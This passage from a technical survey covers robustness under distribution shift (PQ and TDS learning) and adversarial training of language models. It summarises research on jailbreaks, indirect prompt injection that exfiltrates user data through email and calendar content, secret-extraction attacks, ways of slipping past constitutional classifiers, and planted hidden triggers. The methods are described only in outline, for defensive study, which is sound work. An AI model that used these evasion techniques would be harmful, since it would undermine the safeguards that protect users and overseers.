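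The setting is far from that of large models. The tasks differ only by a rotation, and the attacker can alter only the final input, not the examples. Another assumption is that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, although Kumano proves that an idealized form of gradient descent does so in a two-layer case where it trains a single matrix. Robustness also requires more examples. In one comparison, a single example was enough to reach a fixed excess error without an attacker, but the number needed for robust prediction grew with the square root of the number of features.

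Small experiments with ordinary softmax attention are consistent with this. Kumano trained six-layer transformers on two-class problems made from photographs and tested them on classes absent from training. On Caltech256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%.

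## Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs when a model may decline to answer

Robust accuracy covers only attacks within the threat model, and real attackers often have no reason to stay within it. Spammers, for example, sometimes lay a large coloured rectangle over explicit pictures to get them past a filter, a change that exceeds all the usual limits on perturbation size. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves guarantees that hold for any test inputs, even those chosen by an attacker who knows everything about the model. The guarantees require that the model be allowed to decline to answer on some inputs and that it see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to refuse.

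### Unpredictable inputs and repeated mistakes

If a model must answer every time, no guarantee can hold for arbitrary test inputs, because some may be so unlike the training data that nobody could predict their labels. In the extreme case where every training example is the same picture, training provides no information about any other picture, so the model can only guess.

A model that refuses unfamiliar inputs is still vulnerable, because almost every model also makes a few mistakes on inputs that look ordinary. These mistakes hardly matter if they are rare, but an attacker who finds one can send it thousands of times and push the error rate close to 100%. A selective classifier, which may decline to answer, has the same weakness if its refusal rule is fixed in advance, since the attacker only needs one mistake that the rule lets through.

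Thousands of near-identical inputs are suspicious as a group, even though no single copy is. A learner can detect the group only if it receives the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. Such groups can also occur without an attacker. Lung scans from 2020 often showed signs of COVID-19, and many of them resembled each other, but a classifier trained on older scans might not have flagged any one of them as unusual.

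Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate both problems with intervals on a line. Each input is a number, and its label is 1 if it lies in some unknown interval and 0 otherwise. If the training data include inputs with label 1, every number between them must also have label 1. The ends of the interval must lie in the two gaps between these inputs and the nearest training inputs with label 0. The learner avoids all errors by refusing inputs in those two gaps.

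If every training example has label 0, the interval with label 1 could be in any gap between neighbouring training examples. Refusing to answer in every gap would mean refusing nearly everything, so the learner can count the test inputs in each gap, refuse only in gaps that contain more than k of them, and answer 0 everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. No rule that ignores the test inputs could offer the same protection.

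### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned these ideas into a general definition. They assume that a fixed function f gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1, and that f belongs to a known class of functions C, such as all intervals. A PQ learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. Its performance depends on two rates:

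errors on Q = Pr_Q[ x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x) ]

refusals on P = Pr_P[ x is not in S ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the two rates must add up to at most ε. This must hold for every P, every Q and every f in C, and the running time and number of examples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. A learner could easily keep either rate alone at zero by refusing every input or refusing none.

It may seem odd to limit refusals on P when the model will be used on Q. But no learner can promise few refusals on Q, because Q may consist entirely of unpredictable inputs. A limit on P still implies a limit on Q that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance measures this:

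TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The share of inputs the model refuses on Q is at most the share it refuses on P plus TV.

When the mix changes from 90% day pictures (P) to 90% night pictures (Q), TV is 0.8. If a learner refuses 1% of inputs from P, the TV bound only guarantees that it refuses at most 81% of inputs from Q. The density ratio gives a much tighter bound here. If no input is more than Λ times as common in Q as in P, the refusal rate on Q is at most Λ times the rate on P. In this example Λ is 9, so the learner refuses at most 9% of inputs from Q.

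The number of examples that a PQ learner needs depends on the VC dimension of C, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in C can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, neither or either one alone of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, needs a subroutine that finds the function in C with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. This is known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). The algorithm works as follows:

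1. Use ERM to fit a classifier h to the labelled training data.
2. Look for a rival classifier c in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of the test set, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every input on which h and c disagree, and return to step 2.

To find the rival, the algorithm builds an artificial dataset. It includes each training example n + 1 times, with the label that h gives it, and each remaining test input once, with the opposite of the label that h gives it. ERM on this dataset finds the best rival. Disagreeing with h on even one training example would cause n + 1 errors, more than the rival could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs.

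Suppose C contains all intervals, and the 10,000 training examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all have label 0. Then h labels every input 0. The test set has 9,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 copies of a number that falls between two neighbouring training examples. With ε = 7.6%, the first rival is an interval in that gap. It disagrees with h on slightly more than 10% of the test set, so the algorithm refuses the inputs in that gap. The next rival can disagree with h on only a few test inputs in some other gap. The algorithm therefore stops, having refused all the copies and almost no other inputs.

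If the attacker had sent only 500 copies, the first rival classifier would have disagreed with h on about 5% of the test set, and the algorithm would have answered every input. h might then have misclassified all 500 copies. The guarantee limits the *rate* of errors, so it does not protect a system in which a single successful attack does serious damage.

### Why the algorithm works

The proof is simplest for a fixed test set. The n training examples and n test inputs are first drawn from P. An attacker who knows the data, f, h and the algorithm can then replace any of the test inputs with any other inputs. The learner decides which inputs to refuse only after these replacements.

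The limit on errors holds because the true function f is itself a possible rival to h. Both fit the training labels perfectly, so they agree on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The error rate on the test set is therefore at most ε, whatever the attacker did.

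The limit on refusals comes from a counting argument about the original test inputs, before the attack. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. The refused region depends only on h and the rivals, so there are at most about (2n)^(2d/ε) possibilities for which of the 2n original inputs it contains.

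The algorithm never refuses a training example. Suppose that a particular region contains k of the 2n inputs. Training and original test inputs come from the same distribution, so the probability that all k landed in the test set is at most 2^(−k). Adding this up over all the possible regions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of original test inputs in the refused region is at most

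(1/n) × ( (2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) )

A smaller ε thus means fewer errors but more refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues balance the two by setting

ε = √( 2d log₂(2n) / n ) + log₂(1/δ) / n

This value bounds both the errors on the attacked test set and the refusals on the original one. It also bounds the share of the whole test set made up of unaltered inputs that the learner refuses. The attacker may also add training examples, provided that their labels are correct.

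For *future* inputs from P and Q, as PQ learning requires, the constants are larger. With

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

the errors on Q are at most 2ε* and the refusals on P at most ε*. The next table gives these limits for intervals (d = 2) with δ = 5%.

| Size of each dataset (n) | Future errors on Q | Future refusals on P | Errors on an attacked test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
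| 100,000 | 8.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Even for intervals, one of the simplest classes, the bound for future inputs is too weak to be of much use with 10,000 examples, though it is useful with a million. These are worst-case limits, and actual error rates may be far lower.

Without any shift, the limits would be roughly proportional to d/n. Here they are roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving them takes about four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q. For a flexible class with a VC dimension of 10,000, ε* exceeds 100% even with a million examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

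### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues also tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters and made two test sets of 48,000 examples each. Half of each test set consisted of new lower-case examples like those in training. The rest of the natural test set consisted of capital letters. To make the rest of the hostile test set, the attacker took the first example of each lower-case letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 on a scale of 256.

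The simplified method uses URejectron, a variant of the algorithm that needs no labels to decide what to refuse. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then refuses the inputs that most clearly come from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters on both test sets.

SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier at the time, decides what to refuse without seeing any test inputs. The table shows how it did.

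| Inputs | Refused | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Hostile test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet worked well against capital letters, refusing most of them, but not against repeated mistakes. The 76.78% presumably describes the copies alone, because it is too high to be an average over the whole hostile test set, half of which was ordinary letters. The attack used thousands of copies of only eight pictures, so any method that looks at the test inputs could easily spot it. The experiment does not show how well the simplified method would work against an attacker who collected many different mistakes.

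### What the guarantee requires

The correct label of each input must stay the same between training and testing. If a change in the law makes some previously legal pictures illegal, f has changed, and a learner cannot detect this from unlabelled pictures. The theory also assumes that some function in C fits the labels perfectly. If the best function in C has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals add up to less than √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. For the same η and unlimited data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that Rejectron has at most 30% errors and 57% refusals.

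The learner also needs a batch of test inputs before it decides which ones to refuse. This works for a filter that can check a day's pictures together and block some afterwards, but not for a system that must act on each input immediately.

Refusals can also cause harm. If a group is rare in the training data, the model may refuse to answer for many of its members. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

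Another obstacle is that ERM is NP-hard for many simple classes, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP (here P and NP are classes of computational problems, not distributions). Developers can train a neural network in the ordinary way instead, but this may not find the best rival. The proof then no longer applies, because the algorithm might stop while h is still wrong on many test inputs.

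### A fixed cost for each refusal

The slow √(d/n) rate is partly a consequence of limiting errors and refusals separately. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead give each error a cost of 1 and each refusal a smaller cost α. Their method considers every function in C that fits the training data and might therefore be the true one. It then chooses which test inputs to refuse so that the total cost is as low as possible in the worst of these cases. The learner can do this without knowing P or Q. The expected cost per test input is at most

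α × TV + 2d log₂(3n) / n

For intervals with 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.6%. If the TV distance is 10% and a refusal counts a tenth as much as an error, the expected loss is at most 1.6% of the loss from an error. Even a learner that knew exactly which inputs training did not cover would incur the first term by refusing them. Like Rejectron, the method needs ERM for classification, but Kalai and Kanade also give a version for linear regression that provably runs in polynomial time.

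### Learning with one-sided noise

Two standard problems without distribution shift help gauge how computationally hard PQ learning is. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. In agnostic learning, the labels may be arbitrarily noisy, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class. Agnostic learning is much harder, and Rejectron in effect relies on it through ERM.

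Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. Reliable learning lies between PAC learning and agnostic learning in difficulty. A positive reliable learner, for example, must almost never answer 1 when the label is 0, and it must miss nearly as few 1s as the best function in C that never makes that mistake.

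Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier c and then treats the inputs it labels 0 and those it labels 1 separately. For the inputs labelled 0, it proceeds as follows:

1. Combine training inputs, with their true labels, and test inputs, all labelled 1.
2. Train a positive reliable learner on this mixture.
3. Refuse every input that the new classifier labels 1.
4. Repeat with the remaining test inputs until the new classifier would refuse very few of them.

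Almost all the training inputs in the mixture have label 0, so the reliable learner can refuse only a few of them. But as long as c mislabels many test inputs, the learner has to keep finding test inputs to refuse. This is possible because the true function f is never 1 on a training input with label 0 and is 1 on exactly those test inputs that c gets wrong. For the inputs that c labels 1, the algorithm does the same with the labels swapped.

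A small example shows why it has to separate the two groups. Suppose C contains the classifiers that divide a plane by a line through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u. The test inputs also include another opposite pair, v and −v, whose labels are unknown. Any line through the origin that does not touch v puts v and −v on opposite sides, so no classifier in C can single out both for refusal. But if c puts u and v on one side and −u and −v on the other, one line can separate u from v, and another can separate −u from −v.

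Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner can do reliable learning. They place the problem between PAC and agnostic learning with two examples. One uses parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If the training data contain 110 and 011, their labels determine the label of 101, the bitwise sum of the two inputs, but not that of 100. A PQ learner can answer where the training data determine the label and refuse everywhere else. Nobody knew an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, and some cryptographic systems depend on this being hard.

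The other example is conjunctions, rules such as "bits 2, 5 and 9 are all 1". They are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which combine several conjunctions with "or". The problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant and was still open in 2021.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

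*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced TDS learning, in which the learner receives the same data as a PQ learner but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have error at most ε on Q. It must accept with high probability when P and Q are the same, but it may always reject when they differ. An attacker who controls part of the test set could therefore stop a TDS learner from answering any input, whereas a PQ learner could refuse the attacker's inputs and still answer most of the others.

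The advantage is that efficient algorithms exist for many classes if the *training* inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution. The test inputs can be anything. Many of the algorithms rely on polynomials that bracket the unknown function, with

p_low(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x

and a small average gap between the two under P. The inequalities hold for every input, so they hold under any Q. Only the average gap could be larger on the test set, and this average depends only on moments, meaning averages of products of features. If the moments of the training and test inputs match closely enough, the learner can accept.

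*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) describes matching the running times of ordinary PAC learning as the best case for TDS learning. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that this is not always possible, because TDS learning is harder than PAC learning for some classes, including convex sets with normally distributed training inputs. With noisy labels, the error cannot be much lower than the joint error λ, which also limits domain adaptation.

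Moment tests may reject a test set even when the TV distance is much smaller than ε. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) replaces them with a method that removes outliers. The method looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under P, then removes the inputs where that polynomial is largest.

Suppose there is one feature, x, which has a standard normal distribution in training, and 5% of the test inputs have x = 10 while the rest follow the training distribution. The average of x² is then about 6 on the test inputs, instead of 1. Removing every input with |x| above 4 eliminates all the outliers and fewer than one in 10,000 of the other inputs.

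This gave the first TDS learners that accept moderate shifts, with TV up to a constant times ε. It also gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes, including halfspaces (the inputs on one side of a flat boundary) and decision trees. "Efficient" means that for a fixed ε the running time is polynomial in the number of features. For halfspaces with noisy labels, however, the exponent in the running-time bound for PQ learning grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies the exponent by about 16.

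*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning from classification to neural networks that predict a number. The learner builds a list of features from both training and test inputs, and accepts only if the averages of products of these features are close on the two distributions. The guarantee compares the learner's error with that of networks with bounded weights. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth (sigmoid) activations, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For deeper networks or other activations, the running-time bounds grow much faster as ε shrinks. The method fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression, so it doesn't certify a network that a developer has already trained.

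### Turning whole-set rejection into individual refusals

All these efficient algorithms make assumptions about the training inputs. A distribution-free learner must instead work for every P. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that TDS and PQ learning are equally hard for such learners, up to polynomial factors.

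It was already known that a PQ learner can do TDS learning by rejecting the test set if it would refuse to answer on more than a small share of it. The reverse result, that a TDS learner can be used for PQ learning, is surprising because a TDS learner's rejection doesn't show which inputs caused it.

The proof first builds a weak test for whether a single input came from P or Q. Suppose the TDS learner accepts 99% of the time when all m test inputs come from P, but only 9% of the time when they come from Q. If we replace the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 90 percentage points over m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 90/m points or more. Keeping the other inputs fixed at that step gives a test that is slightly more likely to accept an input from P than one from Q. With m = 1,000, the difference might be only 0.09 points.

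Researchers often combine many weak tests into a strong one by boosting, which gives more weight to the inputs that earlier tests got wrong. That does not work here. The TDS learner may accept the reweighted data, and its classifier might then be accurate only for those weights. Klivans and colleagues instead split the input space into regions and run the TDS learner separately in each:

- If the learner usually accepts, the region is finished, and the model uses the resulting classifier there.
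- If inputs from P almost never reach the region, the model refuses everything in it.
- If inputs from Q almost never reach the region, the model can answer anything, because it will make few errors there.
- Otherwise, the learner's rejections provide a new weak test, which splits the region further.

Each test tends to send inputs from P one way and inputs from Q the other. After enough tests, almost all the remaining inputs are separated by whether they came from P or Q. Different paths can lead to the same region, so the number of regions stays polynomial instead of doubling with every test.

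Each finished region that the model refuses contains at most ε times as much of P as of Q, so together these regions contain at most a fraction ε of P. The classifiers that the model uses are wrong on about a fraction ε of Q, and the regions where it answers without a classifier add errors on about another ε of Q. The construction is more a theoretical tool than a practical algorithm, because it takes on the order of m² log(1/ε) levels of tests, which is several million for m = 1,000 and ε = 1%.

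### Hardness for halfspaces, and a way around it

Together with Kalai and Kanade's result, the equivalence implies that distribution-free TDS learning is probably intractable even for halfspaces. An efficient algorithm with error ε could also PAC-learn intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, and when the proof appeared in May 2026, it was not known whether intersections of even two could be learned efficiently. A margin (a guaranteed distance between the inputs and the boundary) probably does not help either. Conjunctions are halfspaces with a margin, so an efficient algorithm for halfspaces with a margin would also solve the old problem of learning DNF formulas.

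Assumptions about the training inputs are one way to avoid this hardness. Klivans and colleagues instead let the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. The learner can then PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time for any P and Q.

Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, so the label is the sign of w·x for some unit vector w, and each input is scaled to length 1. The learner asks for the labels of many random points, multiplies each point by its label (1 or −1) and averages the results. If the points are drawn from a suitably scaled normal distribution, the average approaches w as the number of points grows.

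Suppose the estimate ŵ is within 0.1 of w. For any input x, ŵ·x differs from w·x by at most 0.1. The learner answers if ŵ·x is at least 0.2 away from zero. In that case w·x must have the same sign, so the answer is correct. The learner therefore answers every input whose true distance from the boundary is at least 0.3.

Many training inputs may lie closer to the boundary than that. The learner therefore stretches the space with the Forster transform, which puts a reasonable share of the inputs far enough away, and answers on those. It repeats both steps on the rest until only a small fraction remain.

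This learner does not need unlabelled test inputs to decide what to refuse. With high probability, *every* answer it gives is correct, so an attacker has no mistake to repeat. But with 100 features, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula in the proof requires more than a billion label queries for each round of stretching. The learner may also query arbitrary points, and if the inputs are pictures, most random points look like noise that no person could label.

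## Adversarial training of language models and unforeseen inputs

Adversarial training of image classifiers relies on a small radius ε within which every image keeps its label. Text has no such radius, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and translation can change every word while preserving it. Dangerous inputs may therefore look nothing like the training data, and an attacker can send any text. The research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it saw no effective defence against such unrestricted attacks outside toy settings.

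The goal of training also differs. An image classifier should give the same answer before and after a small change to its input. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a chat model should not produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. Developers often collect prompts that people or other models have found to cause failures, and train on those, which is also called adversarial training. These prompts are only a sample of the possible attacks, so the main question is whether the training also protects against kinds of attack outside the sample.

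### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury, and the system discarded the sentence if that probability exceeded a threshold. The researchers counted any injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophic failure.

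The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. Contractors judged only about a fifth of them to be injurious.
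3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which produced 4,904 more examples.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the kinds of data collected so far, keeping the total number of examples constant.

Failures on ordinary passages were too rare to measure precisely, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to fool the classifier. The average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they did not.

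For deployment, the researchers rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, a much stricter threshold than the 5% used in the attacks. At this threshold, the final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly mattered for stories, because the system could generate another sentence. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. In a test on about 100,000 ordinary passages, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries.

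Adversarial training therefore neither harmed nor improved ordinary performance. Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague using the tool had found a passage with an explicit, violent death that the final classifier accepted, in only about 40 minutes.

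dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' examples. The experiment could not rule this out, because the attacks in the final test used the same tool as those in training. The contractors had also repeated simple tactics, and the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. Most of the examples were borderline, since the instructions rewarded low scores and not severe injuries. dmz did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, and recommended retraining much more often and training on the worst failures.

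### Perturbing internal activations

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to skip the search for inputs and perturb the model's internal activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into early layers f and later layers g, and train it to

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

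The formula is the same as for ordinary adversarial training, except that δ now changes the output of the early layers. Real attackers cannot make this change. The idea is that an unknown input might cause harm by producing a certain internal state, which may be easier to find than the input. Some of the perturbed states do not correspond to any possible input, so the model also trains against threats that do not exist.

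On ImageNet, Casper and colleagues tested networks against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to the new attacks than before.

The advantage was much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on Redwood's original injury data and tested it on Redwood's human-written attacks. Perturbing an early layer improved the corresponding area by only 1.1% more than perturbing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. The results also depended on which layer they perturbed. In some tests on a chat model, both methods strengthened hidden triggers that the researchers had planted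 in it.

Hu and colleagues compared several such defences on Llama3-8B, an open-weight chat model, using 100 harmful requests. The next table shows how often each of four kinds of attack succeeded. It also shows how often at least one attack succeeded, counting a fifth kind that only repeats the request. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

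| Training | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Perturbed activations | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Perturbed embeddings and gradient search | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
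| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Diffusion prompts with perturbed embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Training on perturbed embeddings or activations transferred well to three kinds of attack that were absent from training. But it gave little protection against prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a plausible prompt for a given response.

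Hu and colleagues attribute this to two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst change near each training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent the variety of prompts that people can write. Perturbations reduce only the first error. Their method, in the last row, is meant to reduce both by perturbing the embeddings of prompts generated by a diffusion model.

The method in the last row trains on prompts from the same generator as the attack, so its 32% does not show transfer to an unseen attack. In the row above, training on diffusion prompts alone cut the success of the diffusion attack from 98% to 23%, but random variations still succeeded 88% of the time. More effective training prompts also gave better protection. At equal rates of answering harmless requests, training on the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion attacks,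 compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

Hu and colleagues also bound how much the average worst-case loss can differ between the diffusion model's prompts and the real prompts behind each harmful response. The difference is at most 2Mτ if the average total variation distance between the two sets of prompts is at most τ and the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M. However, nobody knows τ for real language. The bound also applies only to an average, so it does not protect against repeated use of one rare prompt.

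All the defences in the table made the model answer fewer harmless requests. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the new method lowered the success rate of the best attack on each request to 18%, compared with 93% for perturbed embeddings. But it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered, from 75% to 46%, while perturbed embeddings lowered it to 54%.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), another defence, seems to transfer better. It selects a few of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other, and learns how strongly to scale each one. The researchers trained it on one kind of harmful example at a time and compared the results with training on all three kinds.

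| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written attacks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Gradient search | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone, which contain no attempt to get past a defence, worked about as well as training on all three kinds. The defence therefore probably reacts more to the harmful request itself than to signs of a particular attack. But the rejection rates are averages, so the defence could still be weak against one kind. The results of Hu and colleagues also show that a defence can stop several familiar kinds of attack and still fail against prompts from a new generator.

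### Attackers that adapt to the model

Redwood's recommendation to retrain more often is practical if a language model writes the attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini. They wanted the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system's instructions first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text from tools such as a search engine.

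In a typical task, a high-priority message tells GPT-5-Mini never to reveal a secret number. An attacker model then writes a lower-priority message, tests it against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it for a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini trains on the final message by reinforcement learning, and a short program checks whether its answer obeyed the high-priority instruction. The attacker model does not learn, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them against an improving model.

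A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a secret. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusals of them as failures. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks by people who adapt to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
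| New tasks with system-user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| New tasks with system-developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Harmless requests similar to those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests from another dataset | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The result with human attackers is the strongest evidence of transfer, because the model had trained only against another model's attacks and humans could change tactics. The human attackers still succeeded in about 12% of cases. The training caused almost no additional refusals on the other dataset, but it slightly reduced the quality of ordinary chat answers.

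Google DeepMind had less success with some held-out tests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) deals with attacks that hide instructions in content the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. In these tests, the attacker tried to make the model send out the user's private data. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The training data included attacks through email but not calendar events. The next table compares attack success against Gemini 2.0, which had no such training, and Gemini 2.5.

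| Attack method | Email (in training) | Calendar (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (natural language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Protection against random-looking text carried over fully to the calendar, but almost none of the protection against the best natural-language attack did. The two versions of Gemini also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain the whole change.

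These figures come from adaptive attacks, which the researchers optimized against the model they were testing. They had first reused attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 on five tools that were absent from training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 92% to 18%, which would have greatly overstated the model's robustness. The adaptive tests also used tools that were absent from training, but the same three attack methods had helped to produce the training data. The report calls any protection against unknown methods "unquantifiable".

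Combining defences worked best. Warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning alone had reduced it to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, so the warning probably provided most of this protection. Such a warning is less practical when users want the model to share their data, for example to book a flight.

### Classifiers around the model

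Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and train separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. When the constitution changes, developers can generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

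*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two new kinds of attack that got past this system. In one, the attacker spreads a harmful request over a longer text so that no single part looks dangerous. In the other, the model's response is disguised so that it looks harmless without the prompt. More training examples could not fix the second weakness, because the response classifier never sees the prompt.

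Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. Their existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so they did not need a new training method. To compare the systems, they paid people to look for attacks that would work on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions.

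Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but the counts of vulnerabilities are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and the probability of finding two or fewer would be about 20%.

A later version screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Testers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this version, about the same rate as before. No attack in the paid programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside it used substantial effort and automated tools to find some that worked universally.

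The final version also uses the language model's activations to detect harmful content. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, whereas the original classifiers refused 0.38%. Separate classifiers can therefore cause very few unnecessary refusals, at least when they cover a narrow subject such as these weapons.

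### Estimating the probability of rare failures

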